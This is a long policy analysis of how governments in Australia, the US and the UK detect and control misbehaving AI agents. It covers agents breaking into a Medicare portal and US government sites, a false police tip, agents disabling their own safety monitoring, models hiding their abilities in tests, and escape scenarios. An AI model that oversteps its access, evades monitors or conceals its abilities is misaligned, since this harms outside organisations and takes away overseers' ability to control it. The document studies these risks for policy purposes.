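OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

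OpenAI found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It had a particular reason to look because an agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed that incident on 21 July, according to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a guide by the law firm Sparke Helmore. Three days later, the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, recommended isolating AI agents and continuously monitoring their behaviour (ASD 2026). Nobody had told the directorate that an agent had been inside a government server five weeks earlier.

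OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public, and staff first saw the message during a daily check almost 36 hours later. Services Australia has itself been slow to report problems. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, auditors found that it reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator at least 50 days after learning of them. OpenAI's delay of about a month looks fairly short by comparison.

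A duty to report promptly would have removed only part of the delay. If the law had given OpenAI three days to report the breach after finding it, the prime minister's office would have heard after

54 + 3 + 9 = 66 days

instead of 92. To shorten the 54 days, a government would have to make companies monitor their agents while they are running, or do so itself.

### What the agent reached

According to OpenAI's email, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in.

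*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Albanese said there had been no "broader compromises" of government networks. In November he called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The most detailed reassurance came from the company whose agent had broken in. Services Australia could examine its own server and confirmed the flaw within five days of the email, but it had not noticed the break-in during the 83 days before that. An intruder who can run commands on a server can often do far more damage, so the harm was probably limited more by what the agent was looking for than by the portal's defences.

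On 2 October, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported a second breach in Australia. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026).

### A developer in another country

The attack was already over when OpenAI sent its email. If the agent had still been active, Australian officials could have taken the portal offline, but stopping the agent itself would have been up to OpenAI or, if OpenAI refused, the American authorities.

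Australia also depended on OpenAI for information. Services Australia's server might show which commands had arrived, but OpenAI had the records of what it had asked the agent to do and what else the agent had tried. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A less cooperative company could have said nothing, and Australian officials would not have known to ask.

Several Australian AI experts wanted the government to prosecute OpenAI. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Computer crime laws usually apply only if a person meant to gain access without permission. OpenAI's staff had asked for research on medical spending, and an agent is not a person a court can convict.

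A government can still put pressure on a foreign company that wants something from it, such as customers, contracts or land for a data centre. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that the breach increased scrutiny of data centre approvals in Australia. The government's inquiry, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), recommends encouraging leading AI companies to do research and training in Australia, "in order to maximise leverage". This might work, but a government that has persuaded a company to invest billions of dollars in the country may hesitate to punish it. The approach also would not help against a developer that has no business in Australia and wants none.

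Australia has much more control over its own computers. It ordered departments to urgently review their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). In October it took several government websites offline and patched them after researchers used AI to find flaws in a widely used programming language. Neither step required a foreign company's permission, and both also protect against human hackers.

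### The rules Australia has proposed

On 10 November the Australian government said it would create a regulator for AI safety and make safety and security protections mandatory. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that break these rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

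This goes further than the inquiry did. PM&C called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but its recommendation was only to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also found that the government's procedures for cyber incidents worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for a case like this. Because officials were unsure how novel the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early on.

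The inquiry also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's AI did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended the break-in. They could instead ask, for example, whether OpenAI should have let an agent without the usual safeguards use the open internet. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said companies should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

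Whether the rules would have covered this agent depends on how parliament writes them. It was an internal system, so a law that applied only to products on sale in Australia would not have covered it. Penalties for late reporting deter a company only if it expects the regulator to find out, and here the regulator would have had no source of information other than the company. Independent checks would help, but the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of doing them.

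### Claude on American government websites

The US government was no quicker to notice similar behaviour by an American company's models. On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on which web pages it could open. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it had briefed the White House and notified every agency involved.

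Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a model Anthropic was testing submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said the model had not hacked the department's systems. Anthropic told the White House that it had discovered its incidents in late September, and it contacted the State Department on 8 October.

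In the other well-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model wrote in the police form, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" (Prokerala, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). It left the name and contact fields blank.

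Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was sent, almost the same as the interval between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email. The police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The police had received the tip but marked it as spam. They had no reason to suspect that it came from an AI company's test, so they could not raise the kind of "fire alarm" that Congress relies on.

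### Who found out first

The developers were also slow to find some of the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three of the cases. The search missed some other runs with internet access, including one from January that contained the fourth case. The company found these runs in August while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluation group.

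Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, one person working full time would have needed roughly 77 years to review them. The search found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. That is reassuring, though Claude might share blind spots with the Claude models it was checking.

A government that runs its own tests can observe a model's misbehaviour directly, without waiting for a company to report it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute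 observed this and published a report on 4 August, but it had not stopped the model from affecting outsiders during the tests.

| Case | Who detected it | After how long | Who told the government | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, after 83 days | Australia proposed a regulator and mandatory reporting |
| False tip in Philadelphia | Anthropic | About ten weeks | Anthropic, after 81 days | Anthropic cut off live web access for internal evaluations |
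| Visa applications | Anthropic | One to five months | Anthropic, about two weeks after finding them | The White House told AI companies to report incidents immediately |
| UK hacking exercise | UK AISI | In its own testing | Nobody needed to | Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests |

Curi and colleagues note that the White House specified no penalties. Anthropic seems to have reported its incidents faster than OpenAI once it had found them, perhaps because it had just seen the Australian reaction. But the company noticed first in every case except the one where a government body ran the test.

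### Weak evidence about stronger systems

These cases somewhat support the view that governments can keep control. The direct harm was small, the companies could stop their agents, and their records let them work out months later what had happened. Anthropic could cut its models off from the web (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*), and the models could not overrule it. None of this was a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it.

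The governments were in a much weaker position. Australia and the United States learned what had happened because two companies searched their records and chose to disclose what they found. If either company had searched less carefully or kept silent, officials might still not know.

It is hard to predict from these incidents how a much more capable system would behave. The agent in the Medicare case seems to have been trying to finish its research, and the one in Philadelphia was filling in a form. Neither was apparently trying to escape its developer or stay hidden. A system with that aim might avoid leaving a clear record, or interfere with the people and software that read it. There are early signs of such interference. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring"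 (October 2026).

The number of published cases is also a poor guide to the number of actual ones. Suppose agents commit 40 breaches in a year, and the companies find and publish half of them, or 20. If a more capable generation committed 400 breaches and concealed 95% of them, the companies would again publish 20. Even a falling count could mean that agents were concealing a larger share of their breaches rather than committing fewer.

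Current incidents may also make future systems look more dangerous than they will be. Several of these agents ran without the safeguards that public models have, and some had internet access by mistake. Developers can correct these errors, and AI tools may make government websites and monitoring more secure.

The news took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. That delay is easier to generalise from, because it had little to do with the agent's capability. Officials would probably act faster if an agent were deleting patient records. But in the earlier example, a model's weights could leave a data centre in under 14 minutes, and here nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours.

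## What the US government can see and order in late 2026

The US government is better at stopping an AI company than at finding out when it should. In June 2026 it used a single letter to make Anthropic switch off two of its models for every customer. But no federal law requires a company to show officials a new model before releasing it. Officials learned of several incidents this year only when the companies reported them, sometimes weeks late.

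### Who tests the models

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre in the Commerce Department, is the civilian agency that tests AI models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but was renamed because Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). That would pay for 25 researchers if each cost $400,000 a year, including salary, office and computing power.

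The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of the centre's parent institute now fills in. The centre has stopped publishing its safety assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some of its work still comes out through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one example, a test that the company Scale AI built to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models.

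Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope the centre will gain influence and money. Both could happen. Reporting directly to the White House gets bad news there faster, but it also means fewer people decide whether to share that news more widely.

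In June a House committee advanced a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If passed, the bill would make it harder for a president to close the centre. It would not by itself give the centre the kind of authority held by car safety regulators, who crash-test cars, publish the results and set standards that manufacturers must meet.

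CAISI can test only what companies agree to show it. Its parent institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out other leading companies and did not require anyone to publish the test results.

The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times as much money as its American counterpart, and in 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It too depends on the companies' goodwill, since no British law obliges them to hand over a model. Even so, it helped to test the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic released the model in June, and it published an account of the test in which Claude Mythos 5 affected outsiders. Britain's civilian testers therefore seem better equipped than America's to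 examine American models. This comparison excludes the National Security Agency (NSA), which has far more money and staff than either body. The NSA has led the US government's testing of AI hacking skills since June, but its results are secret.

### Emergency and defence production powers

The table lists the government's main instruments, starting with the most forceful.

| Instrument | Binding? | Who enforces it | If a company refuses |
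|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes | Federal agencies and the courts | Court orders, and up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine for wilful refusal |
| Emergency economic powers | Yes | Mainly the Treasury | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilful violations |
| Export controls | Yes | Commerce Department | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilful violations |
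| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Not on access to models | Nobody | The government loses its early look at the model |
| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | No | Nobody | Bad publicity |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate scarce materials and facilities and make companies put government contracts first. Congress wrote it to get military supplies made quickly, so it is better suited to making a company build something than to making it switch something off. A president might try to halt a training run by allocating the company's chips to other work, but a court could well reject that use of the act.

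The act also lets officials demand records, reports and sworn testimony, which may be more useful for controlling AI. President Biden used the act in 2023 to order developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety test results. Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025. A president could issue a similar order without a new law, and it could cover models that a company never intended to release. However, the act's main powers expire unless Congress keeps renewing them, and companies might argue that the act was never meant for routine supervision of an industry.

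Other emergency powers are limited. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions to deal with an extraordinary threat, but only if the threat comes at least substantially from outside the United States. That could cover a Chinese company running stolen model weights, but would hardly cover an American company that had lost control of its own model. A wartime amendment to the Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities if he proclaims a state or threat of war. It might allow him to disconnect a data centre, but courts have had few chances to decide how it applies to the internet.

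Presidents also can't rely on urgency alone to justify an order. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court made him give them back because no law had authorised the seizure. Government lawyers would need a statute that fits an AI emergency, and it would be better to find one beforehand.

### The letter that switched off two Claude models

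Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Digital Policy Alert records that the department withdrew the order on 30 June.

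Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the most likely legal basis for the directive was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese customers. It had never used one so broadly before, and it did not publish this letter or explain its reasons.

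Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that someone had shown the government a way around the model's safeguards, essentially by asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government offered no public evidence against its account.

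The episode is the best evidence so far that the US government can stop a leading company quickly. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, even though the company said hundreds of millions of people were using the model. The government did not need a judge's approval first, and Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the usual rules that let companies challenge an agency in court.

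But an export control restricts who may use a model and does not require the company to turn it off. As Anthropic described the letter, its American employees could have kept running both models. If Mythos 5 had been trying to escape from Anthropic's own computers, an order about foreign customers would not have addressed that danger.

The timing is also evidence of how well the government can spot problems. The government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, yet it acted three days afterward, apparently on a tip. Its testers may have missed the problem, their findings may not have reached the officials who could act on them, or the problem may have been as minor as Anthropic said.

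Because the government gave no reasons, some people suspected that it was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply-chain risk. If the government doesn't have to justify its orders publicly, it can use them against an unpopular company as easily as against a dangerous model. Companies that expect this may become less willing to show officials their weaknesses.

### Up to 30 days with a new model

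Trump's executive order of 2 June is the government's main scheme for examining models before release. Its full text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how the scheme works:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides.
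3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and the order rules out using the scheme to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order provides no new funding.

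The tests cover only cyber capabilities. These are a sensible place to start, because an AI system would probably need to break into other computers to escape. But the scheme might never cover a model that is mediocre at hacking and very good at deceiving its overseers.

The NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the small group of agencies involved could catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have the necessary security clearances and do not depend on money from AI developers. This would take some extra time, but it would give the government a second opinion on tests that a capable model might have learned to pass.

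Outsiders cannot judge how well the scheme works. The White House settled the details with companies in August but had not published them as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The one part of the order backed by penalties tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But as in Australia, the main US computer crime law requires intent, so it works better against a criminal using an AI agent than against a company whose agent does something the company didn't intend.

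The government can also make demands as a customer. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June requires national security agencies to make sure the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A company that will not meet such terms can lose its contracts, but it can keep selling the same model to other customers.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

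On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI.) The name is misleading because the Accord uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, including the chatbots people already use. Another executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to adopt the term but did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's "What's In A Name?" (November 2026).

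*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor assesses it. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

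*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies have since agreed to. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

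The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". By early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises. Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the data centres that AI companies use, are not among the six signatories.

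American companies also hire and pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors must follow public standards, and a federal board has inspected them since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Under the Accord, the AI companies choose the auditors and write the controls that the auditors will assess. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop the standards.

The Accord has one advantage over the June order in that its checks apply during training, so they should cover models that never reach the public. But the reports go to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to send them to the government.

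The promises could still gain some legal force. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn them into law, and a written standard would give Congress a starting point. If a company falsely told customers that it was following the Accord, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat that as deception.

In October, after the visa incident, the White House task force on AI told companies not only to report such behaviour but to fix it immediately, though it set no penalties. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

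### Models that stay inside the companies

The government may have the least opportunity to see the strongest models. In "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

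OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The second point matters for control because a model that helps with the company's own research may have access that no customer would get.

Staff at the two companies have been debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Under the June order, the government's 30-day period comes before a model goes to trusted partners, so it would never begin for a model the company didn't plan to share. The company could still ask the NSA to assess the model during development, but it would have little reason to invite questions about a model it did not plan to sell.

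Outside testers can sometimes learn more when a company gives them access. In October METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. No federal official has a standing right to conduct a similar inspection.

California has gone further than Congress. A state law passed in 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This applies even to models they don't plan to release, but a summary written by the developer is a much weaker check than an inspection. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law gives some protection to employees who disclose serious dangers.

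Without such rules, officials may have to learn about internal models from employees who talk to journalists. Congress learned about the CIA's mail opening in a similar way, from the *New York Times*, more than twenty years after it began.

### What the government would have to prove

Anthropic argued in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. In October Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the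 wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would change.

Other proposals would put the burden of proof elsewhere or create no power to block a model.

| Proposal | What the government would have to prove to block a model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft | That the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | That the developer did not take part in federal testing |
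| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act | That the developer skipped a required evaluation |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (discussion draft) | Mainly about transparency and testing |
| House bill on the federal testing centre | Mainly about the centre's legal status and funding |
| Export controls, under existing law | Nothing in court beforehand |

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a testing programme at the Energy Department, and would fine any company that released one without doing so at least $1 million a day. Officials would only have to show that the company had not complied, which is much easier than showing that the model was dangerous. The Civil Rights Act also requires evaluations before release, but it mainly addresses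 discrimination by algorithms, so passing them would provide little evidence about whether anyone could control the system.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose tests suggest a 5% chance that a model would escape and cause $1 trillion of damage, and delaying its release by a month would cost $2 billion. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the delay is well worth it if it would prevent the escape. But if a judge took "imminent catastrophic risk" to mean that a catastrophe was more likely than not, the government would lose. Another judge might accept that 5% is a serious risk but doubt that it was imminent.

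A more capable model could make this worse. If it hid its abilities during tests, the government would have less evidence to show the court, so the models best at concealment would also be the hardest to block. Making the developer prove that the model is safe would partly solve this, because a lack of evidence would then count against release, but a deceptive model could also mislead the developer.

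There are still good reasons to make the government meet a burden of proof. In June Anthropic lost two products for 18 days without a public explanation. A court hearing would make it harder for a president to punish a company he disliked, and a high standard of proof would protect customers who depend on a model.

Aircraft manufacturers must show that a new aircraft is safe before it can carry passengers. If a danger appears later, the Federal Aviation Administration can ground the aircraft immediately. It used this power in March 2019 to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. A possible compromise for AI is a law that similarly lets officials order a pause of a few days on weak evidence, but requires stronger evidence to extend it.

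None of these bills is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Supporters would have to introduce it again in the new Congress.

### Whether a superintelligence could ignore the law

All these powers work only if someone obeys. *From Slaves to Synths?* argues that a true superintelligence might predict and defeat any attempt to restrain it, or manipulate people into helping it. Licensing, liability and sanctions would then fail to constrain it. On this view, a kill switch is reassuring only while machines can still make mistakes.

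For now, though, the state can act through the company. It can order the directors to shut a model down, order engineers to preserve its records, and send marshals to the data centre if they refuse. In June Anthropic's managers obeyed a government order within hours, and any preferences the models may have had did not affect the outcome. *From Slaves to Synths?* itself treats today's AI systems as tools and property, and holds their creators responsible for the harm the systems cause.

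It also warns that making AI systems legal persons would weaken this arrangement. Companies could blame the systems for accidents, and victims would have to sue a legal person that owned nothing. It suggests instead keeping liability with people and companies, requiring them to be able to trace what their systems do, and making them set aside money for possible damage.

Even then, liability is a poor deterrent against the largest risks, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $1 trillion, but the company's own expected loss is at most

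0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

The threat of a lawsuit won't stop a company that expects to earn $20 billion by taking the risk. Prison might deter its directors more, and the effect of an order issued before the company acts would not depend on how much it could pay.

An AI system might also break the human chain of command by persuading an engineer to ignore an order or convincing officials that none is needed. Anthropic could carry out the June directive only because it still had working control of both models.

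## What the public believes about government control of AI

A government that wants to shut down an AI system needs public support as well as legal power, especially if people like using the system. The order that made Anthropic switch off two models in June lasted only 18 days. Whether a president would risk a longer shutdown depends partly on what voters think of AI and of the government.

No pollster seems to have asked Americans directly whether the US government could keep control of an AI vastly more intelligent than humans. The communications firm Bryson Gillette came closest in a late September 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of those surveyed, 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over such an AI, and 58% opposed companies building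 it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

The US government consists of humans, so anyone who expects humans to have little or no control should expect the same of the government. Others might be pessimistic only about the government, because they expect a company or a foreign state to control a superintelligence that the US government could not. If people answered consistently, at least 61% would therefore be pessimistic when asked directly about the government. They might not be consistent, since "humans" may make them think of ordinary people, while "the US government" may make them think of an army.

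### Could, should and will

The 61% figure is only about whether people could keep control of a very capable AI. Reports on AI polls often merge that question with two others: whether the government should make sure that people keep control, and whether it will.

The best evidence on what the public wants the government to do comes from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. Only about half attached the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, the main argument for a government-run race to superintelligence.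 But people rated each goal separately, so the poll doesn't show how much of a lead over China they would give up for better control.

People are much less confident that the government will succeed. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults in May, and about two-thirds doubted that US government policy would make sure people use AI appropriately. Republicans were split, while most Democrats and independents were doubtful. "Appropriately" is vague, and someone who answered no could have been thinking of faked videos or cheating at school. The survey also came before the government's June order to Anthropic and the White House Accord in September, so opinion may have changed since.

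Wanting the government to act and doubting that it will are compatible. If the same people had answered both polls, the smallest possible overlap would be

80% + 67% − 100% = 47%

or nearly half of them. A politician who took the 8 in 10 as a vote of confidence would be badly mistaken. In the October poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports little confidence in either party to manage it.

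Answers about "the government" also depend on who is running it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. Overall confidence barely changed. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Fox News polls in which 39% of voters were confident in 2023, under Joe Biden, and 36% in January 2026, under Donald Trump. Some of this distrust is probably distrust of the president. If so, it is poor evidence about whether the agencies could control an AI system, and the partisan gap could reverse again after the next presidential election.

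### Support for an off switch

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of advanced AI, asked the most detailed questions about control. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The percentages below are from its *AI Toplines* (2026).

| Proposal | Form of the question | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | Agree or disagree | 86% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
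| Congress should address a serious risk of losing control | Agree or disagree | 84% | 87% | 82% | 82% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies show they can control it | Agree or disagree | 82% | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| Required government review before release | Choice between this and voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| Government safety testing of AI models | Support or oppose, after hearing both sides | 59% | 56% | 65% | 56% |

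The question did not define the off switch, which could mean anything from withdrawing a model to cutting a data centre's power. It also didn't mention any drawbacks. Only 6% objected, but few people would object to having a switch they never expect to need. A voter might feel differently about using the switch if doing so stopped her pension payments for a week.

The statement about Congress combines two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should address it. Someone who thinks the risk is small but sees no harm in Congress looking into it cannot answer accurately. The result therefore does not show how many of the 84% who agreed fear losing control and how many merely favour precautions.

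In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 74% of voters aged 18 to 34 wanted the off switch and 77% wanted Congress to act. But only 50% of them preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters.

People seem willing to let the government stop a company, but less sure about giving it the final say on safety. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey from the same month, 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say, 16% chose the company, and 35% chose neither. The word "found" may account for some of that difference, because it means the risk in the first question has already been established. In real disputes, like the one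 over Claude Fable 5, the two sides usually disagree about whether the system poses a risk.

Two polls from September show that people are alarmed about AI but moderate in their demands. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. A government could address that fear by controlling users, even if it couldn't control a superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This is consistent with the 58% who opposed superintelligence, since someone can want better medical software but not a machine that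 outthinks everyone.

### Experts and the public

In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. The experts were people in the United States who had presented work at AI conferences. Among them, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

The public and the experts disagreed much less about the government. 62% of the public had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively, as did 53% of the experts. Evidently, either knowing more about AI makes people more optimistic about it or optimists are more likely to study it, but neither knowledge nor optimism seems to give people much faith in regulators.

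The experts Pew surveyed are not necessarily experts on controlling AI. Someone who presents a paper on medical imaging knows a lot about AI, but may never have tested whether a monitor can catch a deceptive model. Many of the experts also make their living from AI. Their average opinion would be more informative if Pew had asked about particular methods of control and separately reported the answers of people who work on those methods.

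### What has changed since 2018

Americans became much more worried about AI in 2023 and have stayed about as worried since. In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 38% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share was 52% in August 2023 and 52% again in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). AI systems improved greatly between those last two surveys, so general concern does not seem to rise steadily as AI becomes more capable.

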